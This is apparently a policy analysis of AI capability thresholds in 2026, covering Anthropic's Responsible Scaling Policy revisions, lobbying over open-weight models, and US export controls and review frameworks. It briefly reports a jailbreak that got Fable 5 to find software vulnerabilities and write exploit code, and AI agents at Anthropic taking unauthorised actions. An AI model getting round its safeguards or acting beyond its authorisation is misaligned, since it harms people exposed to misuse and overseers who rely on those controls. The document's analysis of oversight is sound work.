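People who favoured restraint also organised that week. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison (2026) places in the same series of events in *Open letters about AI development*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The employees were worried about automated AI research, but their letter shows that advances in AI can lead insiders to organise for limits as well as against them.

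### Public worry and OpenAI's change of position

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Those who said too fast included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. This majority is a large potential constituency for restriction, but 39 per cent of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the published findings do not cover open models.

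In November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reports. The people who live near a data centre are an obvious base for opposition to it. Published weights have no such local base, and the people who might be harmed by their misuse do not know this in advance. General worry about AI may therefore help a rule on open models less than the polls suggest.

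OpenAI's position moved in the opposite direction from what the deferred-conflict argument predicts. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system for powerful models. By March 2025, the company wanted to voluntarily submit its models for federal review in return for protection from state rules on frontier models (Insurance Journal, 2025). Leading AI companies had generally stopped asking for regulation and begun to emphasise growth and competition with China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). OpenAI also urged California not to duplicate federal safety frameworks.

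On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory rules based on capability before the session ended. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, made the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, where he also endorsed four California bills. He said OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the "recent jump in capabilities". In July, the company's support for mandatory outside audits in Illinois had already pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

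Politics may explain some of the change. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected Washington to be harsher after the midterms and planned to start a campaign for AI "speed limits" immediately afterwards. Meta was building closer ties with Democrats at the same time. OpenAI also backed state laws while its president was helping to fund a committee that wanted to override them. Stan (2026) examines this contradiction in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

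The request also postpones some of the hardest questions. In a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that there are no agreed tests for several of the dangers the plan covers. OpenAI would have a government centre develop the tests later, together with the companies that have to pass them. Several provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which the plan does not define. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

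OpenAI did not side with those who wanted to restrict open models either. Lehane warned against turning safety rules into "open-weights policy by another name" and thought open models could help with cybersecurity. He wanted the rules to cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems. But he also expected open models to approach today's frontier. A fixed threshold would then eventually cover models that he would now exempt.

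### Whether closed developers are protecting themselves

Openness advocates suspect that the leading developers want rules that would hurt their competitors, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that the companies with the best closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. Masnick adds that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Stanciuc similarly says that the requirements OpenAI requested suit a company with plenty of money.

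Amodei replied that the tests he wanted would also apply to Anthropic's own closed models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter defending open weights, although both depend on selling access to closed models. Their signatures are weak evidence against a simple conspiracy of closed developers. They signed only after their absence had become news, and Anthropic was then the only frontier developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

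Both camps have plenty of self-interest, so it cannot settle which is right. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the many businesses that run open models on their own computers. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers for the extra trade. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists wrong about drink. Likewise, a rule that enriches Anthropic could still prevent a pandemic.

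The more serious form of the charge is that even a uniform test can burden open developers more than closed ones, whatever anyone's motives, because open developers cannot respond to a failure by adding safeguards and selling access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but thinks restricting access may favour large companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. Closed developers would be easier to believe if they accepted a comparable burden, such as the release schedule the Manhattan Institute proposed.

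### Rising, or changing sides

Lobbying over AI has clearly grown since 2023, but it is harder to show that thresholds caused the growth. The industry also grew enormously in those years, and no government has yet enforced a capability threshold against an open model. Lobbying surged mainly when a rule was about to become binding or a government seemed ready to act. If a compromise leaves its terms vague, lobbying is therefore likely to surge again when officials have to apply it.

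There is less evidence that this pressure will always favour openness. France became less willing to regulate once it had a company to protect, and OpenAI became more willing as its models improved and the political climate changed. Mistral went from publishing its models to keeping its best one private. Both camps should expect to lose some allies before a model reaches the threshold, and neither can safely assume it will be the stronger by then.

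Opponents of a restriction have one advantage that spending figures don't show, because even a short delay gives a developer time to publish its weights.

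## One company's threshold policy and its revision

A company that sets its own threshold can change it without anyone's permission. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was the first framework of its kind when Anthropic published it in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

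Anthropic wrote the RSP alone and for its own closed models, so it never had to bargain with openness advocates, and nobody outside the company could enforce the policy. But the RSP was built on if-then commitments, and Anthropic rewrote it as its models came near the higher thresholds. The revision is therefore some evidence of how well a threshold promise holds up as the threshold gets closer, though only for the kind of promise that is easiest to change.

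### Safety levels and a promise to pause

The first version of the policy sorted Anthropic's safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The models of 2023 needed only ASL-2. A model that could help people make biological weapons would need ASL-3, with stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. The policy, as quoted by Mowshowitz, said Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models advanced faster than its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

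Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would require. It promised to write the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In March 2025 it withdrew that promise, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. It activated ASL-3 two months later, when ASL-4 was still mostly undefined.

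The policy also had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause so that it could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this clause, in a footnote, made all of the commitments conditional in principle.

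Other changes that October gave the company more room for judgement. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months and dropped a fixed safety margin. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would previously have triggered stricter safeguards, but now it only prompted more testing. Anthropic made these changes partly because tests went out of date quickly and the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. But a restriction advocate who had approved of the original terms could no longer tell from the text which test result would stop a model.

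### What happened at the first threshold

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution, since its biology tests had left its models in the grey zone.

The main result was a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work on the RSP, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) without a policy of this kind. The work depended on people in many departments who had other priorities. They had to build the classifiers into the products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions and get partner companies to run the same checks. A public goal backed by the leadership gave them all a reason to cooperate.

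Anthropic (2026) reported in its review of the policy that it had done all this at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and some companies later introduced similar classifiers.

The results for security were more mixed. Anthropic concentrated on limiting how much data could leave its network, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thought this was probably a reasonable bet, but worried that it had drawn effort away from dull, routine improvements. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 had to stop sophisticated employees from stealing the weights. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended the standard to exclude such employees, arguing that jailbreaks were more likely than theft to lead to mass misuse. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month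 that it had to meet it.

Even so, ASL-3 is good evidence that a company will keep a threshold promise when it can do so and still sell its models. Anthropic, like OpenAI with GPT-5.5, could keep selling with safeguards attached, but a developer of open-weight models would not have had that option.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). For each major danger, a table in the new policy lists both the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

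The difference between Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plan is greatest for models that could automate AI research. The company recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even the most capable governments could not steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run research projects on security, keep detailed records of how it develops AI, test its models' behaviour and publish reports with some outside review. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone.

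Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause and instead promised to publish two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous its models are, including some it uses only internally.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is well protected, it will wait until its own protection is as good. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

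Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Previously Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not follow. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In principle both policies depend on what competitors do, but when nobody knows what that is, safeguards stay strong under the old policy and weaker under the new one.

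### Anthropic's three reasons

The first reason Anthropic gave for the revision was ambiguous evidence. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it was unsure whether its models had crossed one, which left it with a weak case to present to others.

Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards growth and competition. Finally, no single company could provide some of the safeguards that the higher levels seemed to need. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have filled in the blank levels with requirements that were easy to meet, but it thought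 this would go against the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it probably could not meet some of the higher levels' requirements alone, and hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. The original policy therefore relied on agreement becoming easier over time. When it did not, the undefined levels became a problem, because defining them honestly would have meant promising something Anthropic did not expect to deliver.

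The political reason is a weaker justification for a permanent change. Critics replied that companies help create the political climate. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes the problem needs collective action, it should push harder for regulation, and Mowshowitz complains that its leaders rarely explained the situation with enough urgency. The climate can also change quickly. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A temporary suspension of the pause promise, with a date for reconsidering it, would have suited this reason better.

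### Pressure on the people who judge

Karnofsky led the rewrite and published his own account of it the day Anthropic released the new policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he is not a neutral source, but parts of his account were uncomfortable for the company. He wrote that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. Everyone knew that declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed could greatly damage the company, because the old policy would then call for a pause or slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

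A severe consequence can make a threshold less reliable. Suppose a company's model has crossed a threshold, and declaring this would force a pause that loses the company 100 units. If it stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that outsiders will find out and the company will lose 200. Silence has an expected loss of only 40, so the company has a reason to stay silent. The chance of discovery would have to be more than 50 per cent for silence to be the worse choice. If a declaration instead led only to extra reports and research, with a loss of 10, the company would do better to declare. This incentive can matter even if nobody lies, because staff can favour the more convenient interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

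Anthropic responded by making the consequence milder, which helps honesty but gives up much of the protection the threshold was supposed to provide. The pressure Karnofsky describes also came from the company judging its own models. An outside judge with nothing to lose from a pause would not have felt it in the same way.

Karnofsky also had a broader objection to rigid promises. He thought they make it harder to do the wrong thing later if people have predicted the future well, but can prevent them from doing the right thing if they haven't. In his view, nobody could yet reliably describe when a company should pause on its own. He expected that some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity and that, without convincing evidence of danger, the company would seem to be raising a false alarm. He thought a pause might still be right one day, but he did not want Anthropic to be committed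 to pausing as soon as it believed its models were dangerous.

He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, and gave the example of a runner who does better trying for a personal best than for a world record. The first results give his view some support. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks by its own methods at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. But Anthropic chose a goal that it already had moderate confidence of reaching, and it assessed the result itself.

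Karnofsky also said the company did not wait until it needed the escape clause because abandoning its promise at the last moment might have led other developers to conclude that anyone could drop such commitments once they became inconvenient. He had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so a promise that Anthropic was legally free to change at any time took about a year to change. This suggests that reputation and internal procedure provide some protection.

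### A broken promise or an honest correction

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Its critics replied that its staff had encouraged people to believe it was more binding than that. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had meant only that it was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them.

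Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, largely conceded the point. Mowshowitz reports that Thomas thought the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. But he thought version 3.0 was a better policy, and that the original approach of setting precise thresholds years ahead had led to bad priorities.

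Hardly anyone in this argument wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka thought the company was right to drop the old policy, which he considered unworkable, but that people should still hold it responsible for breaking its word. Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later. He objected most to Anthropic's being prepared to pass a threshold before anyone else. Under the 2024 clause, it could lower its safeguards after a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, when its own models would add little to the danger.

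He also disputed Karnofsky's complaint that people had treated the RSP as sacred, arguing that their anger was the only thing that could enforce it. This is a strong point about any voluntary commitment, because if a company persuades the public to judge each revision purely on its merits, there is no longer a penalty for breaking a promise, and the promise adds nothing to the company's judgement at the time.

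Williams and Freund viewed the revision negatively at first but became more favourable. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. But they had never thought a pause was likely. In their view, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the escape clause, or admit that it would not pause and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option, but noted that the company still sets its own goals and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Chris Painter of METR also welcomed the reports, but feared that without a fixed threshold the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that caused alarm.

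The RSP most resembled a bargain between camps in how other people relied on it. According to Mowshowitz, many people who feared catastrophe saw it as an unofficial compromise, in which they accepted continued development because Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell short. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, argued that the company had also used the commitments to recruit safety-minded staff and to promote voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruitment but disputed the claim about regulation, arguing that companies had meant to show that such commitments worked so that legislators could adopt them. Either way, Anthropic got some of the policy's benefits at the start, and the people who had relied on its promise had no say when it changed the terms.

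### Whether conditional promises wasted time

In an exchange with Karnofsky after the rewrite, Habryka argued that around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow development directly and asking for conditional promises that would take effect later. He said most of the talent and money went to the conditional plan, including the organisations that were to develop the tests. He now considered that plan a failure. "There are no ifs, there are also no thens," he wrote, meaning that there were no reliable tests to trigger a pause and no binding commitment to pause.

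Karnofsky agreed that political will to slow AI had been much weaker than he had hoped. But he thought this was an even stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate slowdown, for which he had seen almost no support. He also thought that, political support aside, a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point the original RSP implied. In his view, the models of 2023 posed little catastrophic risk, so stopping then would have given up useful safety research and experience for almost no added safety.

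Habryka answered that he had not been proposing a pause in 2023. He meant measures such as legal liability for harm, taxes on AI chips and limits on new data centres, which would slow development a little straight away and make stronger action easier later. Karnofsky thought it unfair to compare such a broad group of policies with the narrow goal of getting companies to adopt RSPs.

Neither Habryka nor Karnofsky could point to much success in slowing AI. California's SB 1047, which Habryka cited as the closest anyone had come to direct liability, was vetoed. The conditional approach had more influence on legislation, since California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Those laws adopt the RSP's approach to documentation, but Karnofsky himself said that nobody had come close to regulation requiring a pause under certain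 conditions.

Habryka's claim about wasted effort is harder to test. He estimated from memory that roughly 60 per cent of talent and funding went to the conditional plan, while Karnofsky doubted that most people in AI safety had worked on it at all. Habryka lowered one of his own figures during the exchange, and ended by attributing 15 to 20 per cent of Anthropic's safety-related work to the RSP. The more important disagreement is about how governments become willing to restrict a technology. Years spent preparing for a future threshold are partly wasted if governments learn by passing small restrictions. But if they act only once they can see a danger, early campaigns may achieve little, and it makes sense to spend the time on tests and safeguards.

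### Redrawing the line for automated research

Between February and July, Anthropic made four smaller changes to the policy, several of which concerned what would count as crossing a threshold. In May it rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to match the danger it had in mind more closely. It lowered the harm required, so that the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, rather than far more destructive. But it raised the level of ability required, and a model must now be able to replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

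The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research changed most often. The table shows how it changed, based on the change record in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the texts of the different versions.

| Version | Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | At a lower level, a model that can do all the work of a junior remote researcher; at a higher level, one that dramatically speeds up AI progress |
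| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same doubling, but of overall AI progress and not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI and likely to accelerate further |

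Version 3.0 no longer contains the lower level from 2025. Two weeks before its release, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the policy's change log that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that level, but that confidently ruling out that it did was becoming "increasingly difficult". The timing looks suspicious, but the main new duty at that level was to publish an argument that the company had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing harmful goals, and Anthropic had already started to publish reports on that risk. It had more to gain from changing what reaching the higher level would require.

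The July revision also settled how to treat AI tools that only keep progress from slowing. If progress would have slowed by half without the tools but kept its old pace with them, AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement and a steady pace gives no sign of that. The company acknowledged that the idea had proved difficult to turn into a test. Since one company's specialists needed this many attempts to define a threshold for their own use, two hostile camps would probably struggle to write one that lasted.

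### The threshold arrives

On 2 November 2026, in documents for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for automated research. It added that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it had happened, and that it might rewrite the policy again, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing. Eight days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this finding on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. It had just judged, though without certainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two findings are compatible because version 3.4 of the policy covers a doubling of progress that Anthropic expects as well as one it has already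 observed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had extensive access to private information, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic assesses itself. However, readers still cannot check the conclusion properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

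People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers if AI research accelerated dramatically. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without a pause, possibly one of several years, or a near-pause. The company would have had to choose between a long pause, the escape clause and a hurried rewrite while it was offering its shares to the public. It avoided that choice by revising the policy nine months earlier. According to the deferred-conflict argument, the dispute comes when a model reaches the threshold, but in this case the people bound by the promise anticipated the threshold and settled the matter among themselves beforehand.

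Anthropic has held back some work since it dropped the promise. In September it paused some training and testing after its AI agents took unauthorised actions (International Business Times, *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents*, 2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei wants AI development to slow down but still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz had pledged in April to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt its own interests.

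The November pause may turn out to be such a case. It suggests that a company can show restraint without having promised to. But Anthropic decided when to begin the pause and can decide when to end it, so a rival camp that had made concessions in return could not make it last.

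## How the US government acted on advanced models in 2026

A government can stop a model's release in a way the developer cannot reverse alone. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline three days after releasing them. By August, officials had also written a framework for testing advanced models before release and had to decide whether it should cover open models.

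### An order that ruled out licensing

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

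In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose these partners together, and the partners would use their early access to better secure critical infrastructure. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days of government access. The investor David Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

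The order does not mention open weights, but officials may not use its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. It deals only with cyber ability, while much of the case for restricting open models concerns biology, where Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage. The order does not call for a threshold for biological ability.

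### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work, while Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand. A person close to the company said officials had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

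On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The public learned the reasons indirectly, through Anthropic and Reuters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Reuters saw the letter three days later and found that Lutnick had cited a different danger, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. The two reasons are compatible, since a jailbreak matters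 more if a hostile army can exploit it. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military uses he had in mind.

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a more serious flaw that Amazon and five other companies had found, which gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

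Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. If Anthropic was right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and officials had acted without regard to marginal risk. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check Anthropic's claim.

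The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies, a power it had never used, according to an expert consulted by Reuters. Ten days earlier, Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing under his order. Lutnick's action did not legally conflict with the order, which left the departments' other legal powers intact, but a developer could hardly have predicted it from the order.

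Export law normally covers handing over a technology, but someone who uses Fable 5 sends it a question and gets an answer without receiving the model. Harvard Law Review considers the Commerce Department's theory a stretch, and one company sued over it on 23 June. The Harvard analysis also suggests that giving someone the weights probably does count as handing over technology, so the government might have a better case against a developer about to send weights abroad. But export regulations exempt software already widely available, so the government's case would probably weaken once the weights were public.

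### Eighteen days to reach terms

The controls hurt people who were using the models for defence. By 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift them. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained under the controls. Mythos 5 came back first because officials could choose who used it.

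Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. DW lists what the company had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity.

Anthropic's own, more detailed list promised government evaluators earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them and a large amount of computing power for testing and research. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests.

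Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Almost any new event could count as a change of circumstances, so Anthropic had little protection against a second shutdown even though it had accepted specific duties.

### The August framework and its exemption

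On 4 August White House staff showed the testing framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They did not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The last two conditions are not clearly defined, so companies and officials may disagree about which models qualify. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework will probably cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX. During a review, the model would sit in a high-security environment and the developer's employees would have limited access to it.

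The exemption for open-weight models is well sourced. Ramkumar reported it in the Wall Street Journal, Axios attributed it to several people briefed on the meetings, and three people familiar with the policy confirmed it to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Axios, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models "once they've been released". If this is close to the actual wording, officials could still ask for a review before release.

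There is less evidence that the government might review open models later. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that exempt models might face review if their capabilities made a breakthrough. Mitchell does not mention a capability trigger, and neither account includes a test or a score. These reports suggest that officials kept the option of reviewing open models, but not that they had adopted a threshold for them.

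The meeting took place 11 days after Nvidia published its open letter. The previous week, Nvidia's chief executive had met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary. The timing fits the idea that companies lobby hardest when a government is about to act, though none of the reports shows that the meetings led to the exemption.

Some developers of open models were unhappy with it anyway. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Others thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up. People who wanted stricter rules and people who wanted fewer both criticised the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but saw none for hiding how the programme worked.

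### Whether this is a threshold compromise

The August framework is not yet a threshold compromise, because its threshold applies only to closed models and open models are exempt however capable they become. Extending it to open models above a certain capability would bring it closer, though a voluntary review would still be a weak restriction. The table shows what the order and the press reports contain on the six questions that a compromise needs to settle. "Blank" again means there is no definite answer.

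| Question | Closed models | Open models, if officials extend the framework |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Cyber ability, with a classified test | Blank |
| Where is the line? | "State-of-the-art" ability and a national security risk, without clear definitions | A breakthrough in capability, according to one second-hand report |
| Who decides? | The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials | Blank |
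| Who must prove the case? | Blank | Blank |
| What follows? | A voluntary review of up to 30 days; blank if it goes badly | Possibly a review |
| How does a restriction end? | Blank | Blank |

The order's most important gap for closed models is that it does not specify what happens when a review finds a serious danger. It does not allow officials to refuse permission. They could try to persuade the developer to wait, or they could use another law, as Lutnick did in June. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime".

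Passing a review may not protect a developer. The government tested Fable 5 before its release and, according to a person who spoke to Reuters, also approved it.

The events of June and August suggest opposite policies on open models. In June officials acted because someone had found a way around a model's safeguards. Anyone with modest skill can remove an open model's safeguards, so an open model as capable as Fable 5 would fail by that standard. Under the August exemption, its developer would not have to consider a review. The developer cannot know which approach officials would take, and neither camp can claim that the government has settled the matter in its favour.

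### How long the government has

NTIA's "policymaking runway" is the time between a closed model crossing a dangerous threshold and an open model catching up. During that time, officials can still agree on a rule and put it into force.

In July, the AI Security Institute estimated that this lag was four to seven months for cyber ability. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, measured general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He calculated that on 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Because Raschka used a different measure, his figure does not mean that the cyber lag halved after October.

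Suppose officials need six months to act after a closed model crosses the threshold: two to confirm it, three to agree on a rule and one to give developers notice. If the first comparable open model comes seven months after the closed one, the rule takes effect a month before that model is released. If it comes after four months, it could be public two months before the rule takes effect. Testing closed models before release tells officials about new abilities sooner, but a 30-day review adds at most about a month of warning.

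In 2026, US officials took about three and a half months to produce voluntary rules that left terms undefined and did not cover open models. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had spent the past ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the June order, so the work had begun by about 21 April. Companies saw the framework 15 weeks after that. The same amount of time would use up most of a four-month lag.

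One such period may already have ended. Closed models first completed the AI Security Institute's simulated takeover of a company network in April. If open models were four to seven months behind on this task, they would have reached the same level between August and November. The lag is an estimate for cyber ability in general, so it cannot show when an open model would complete this particular test. But officials knew about the closed models' abilities when they wrote the August framework, and they chose to deal with open models later.

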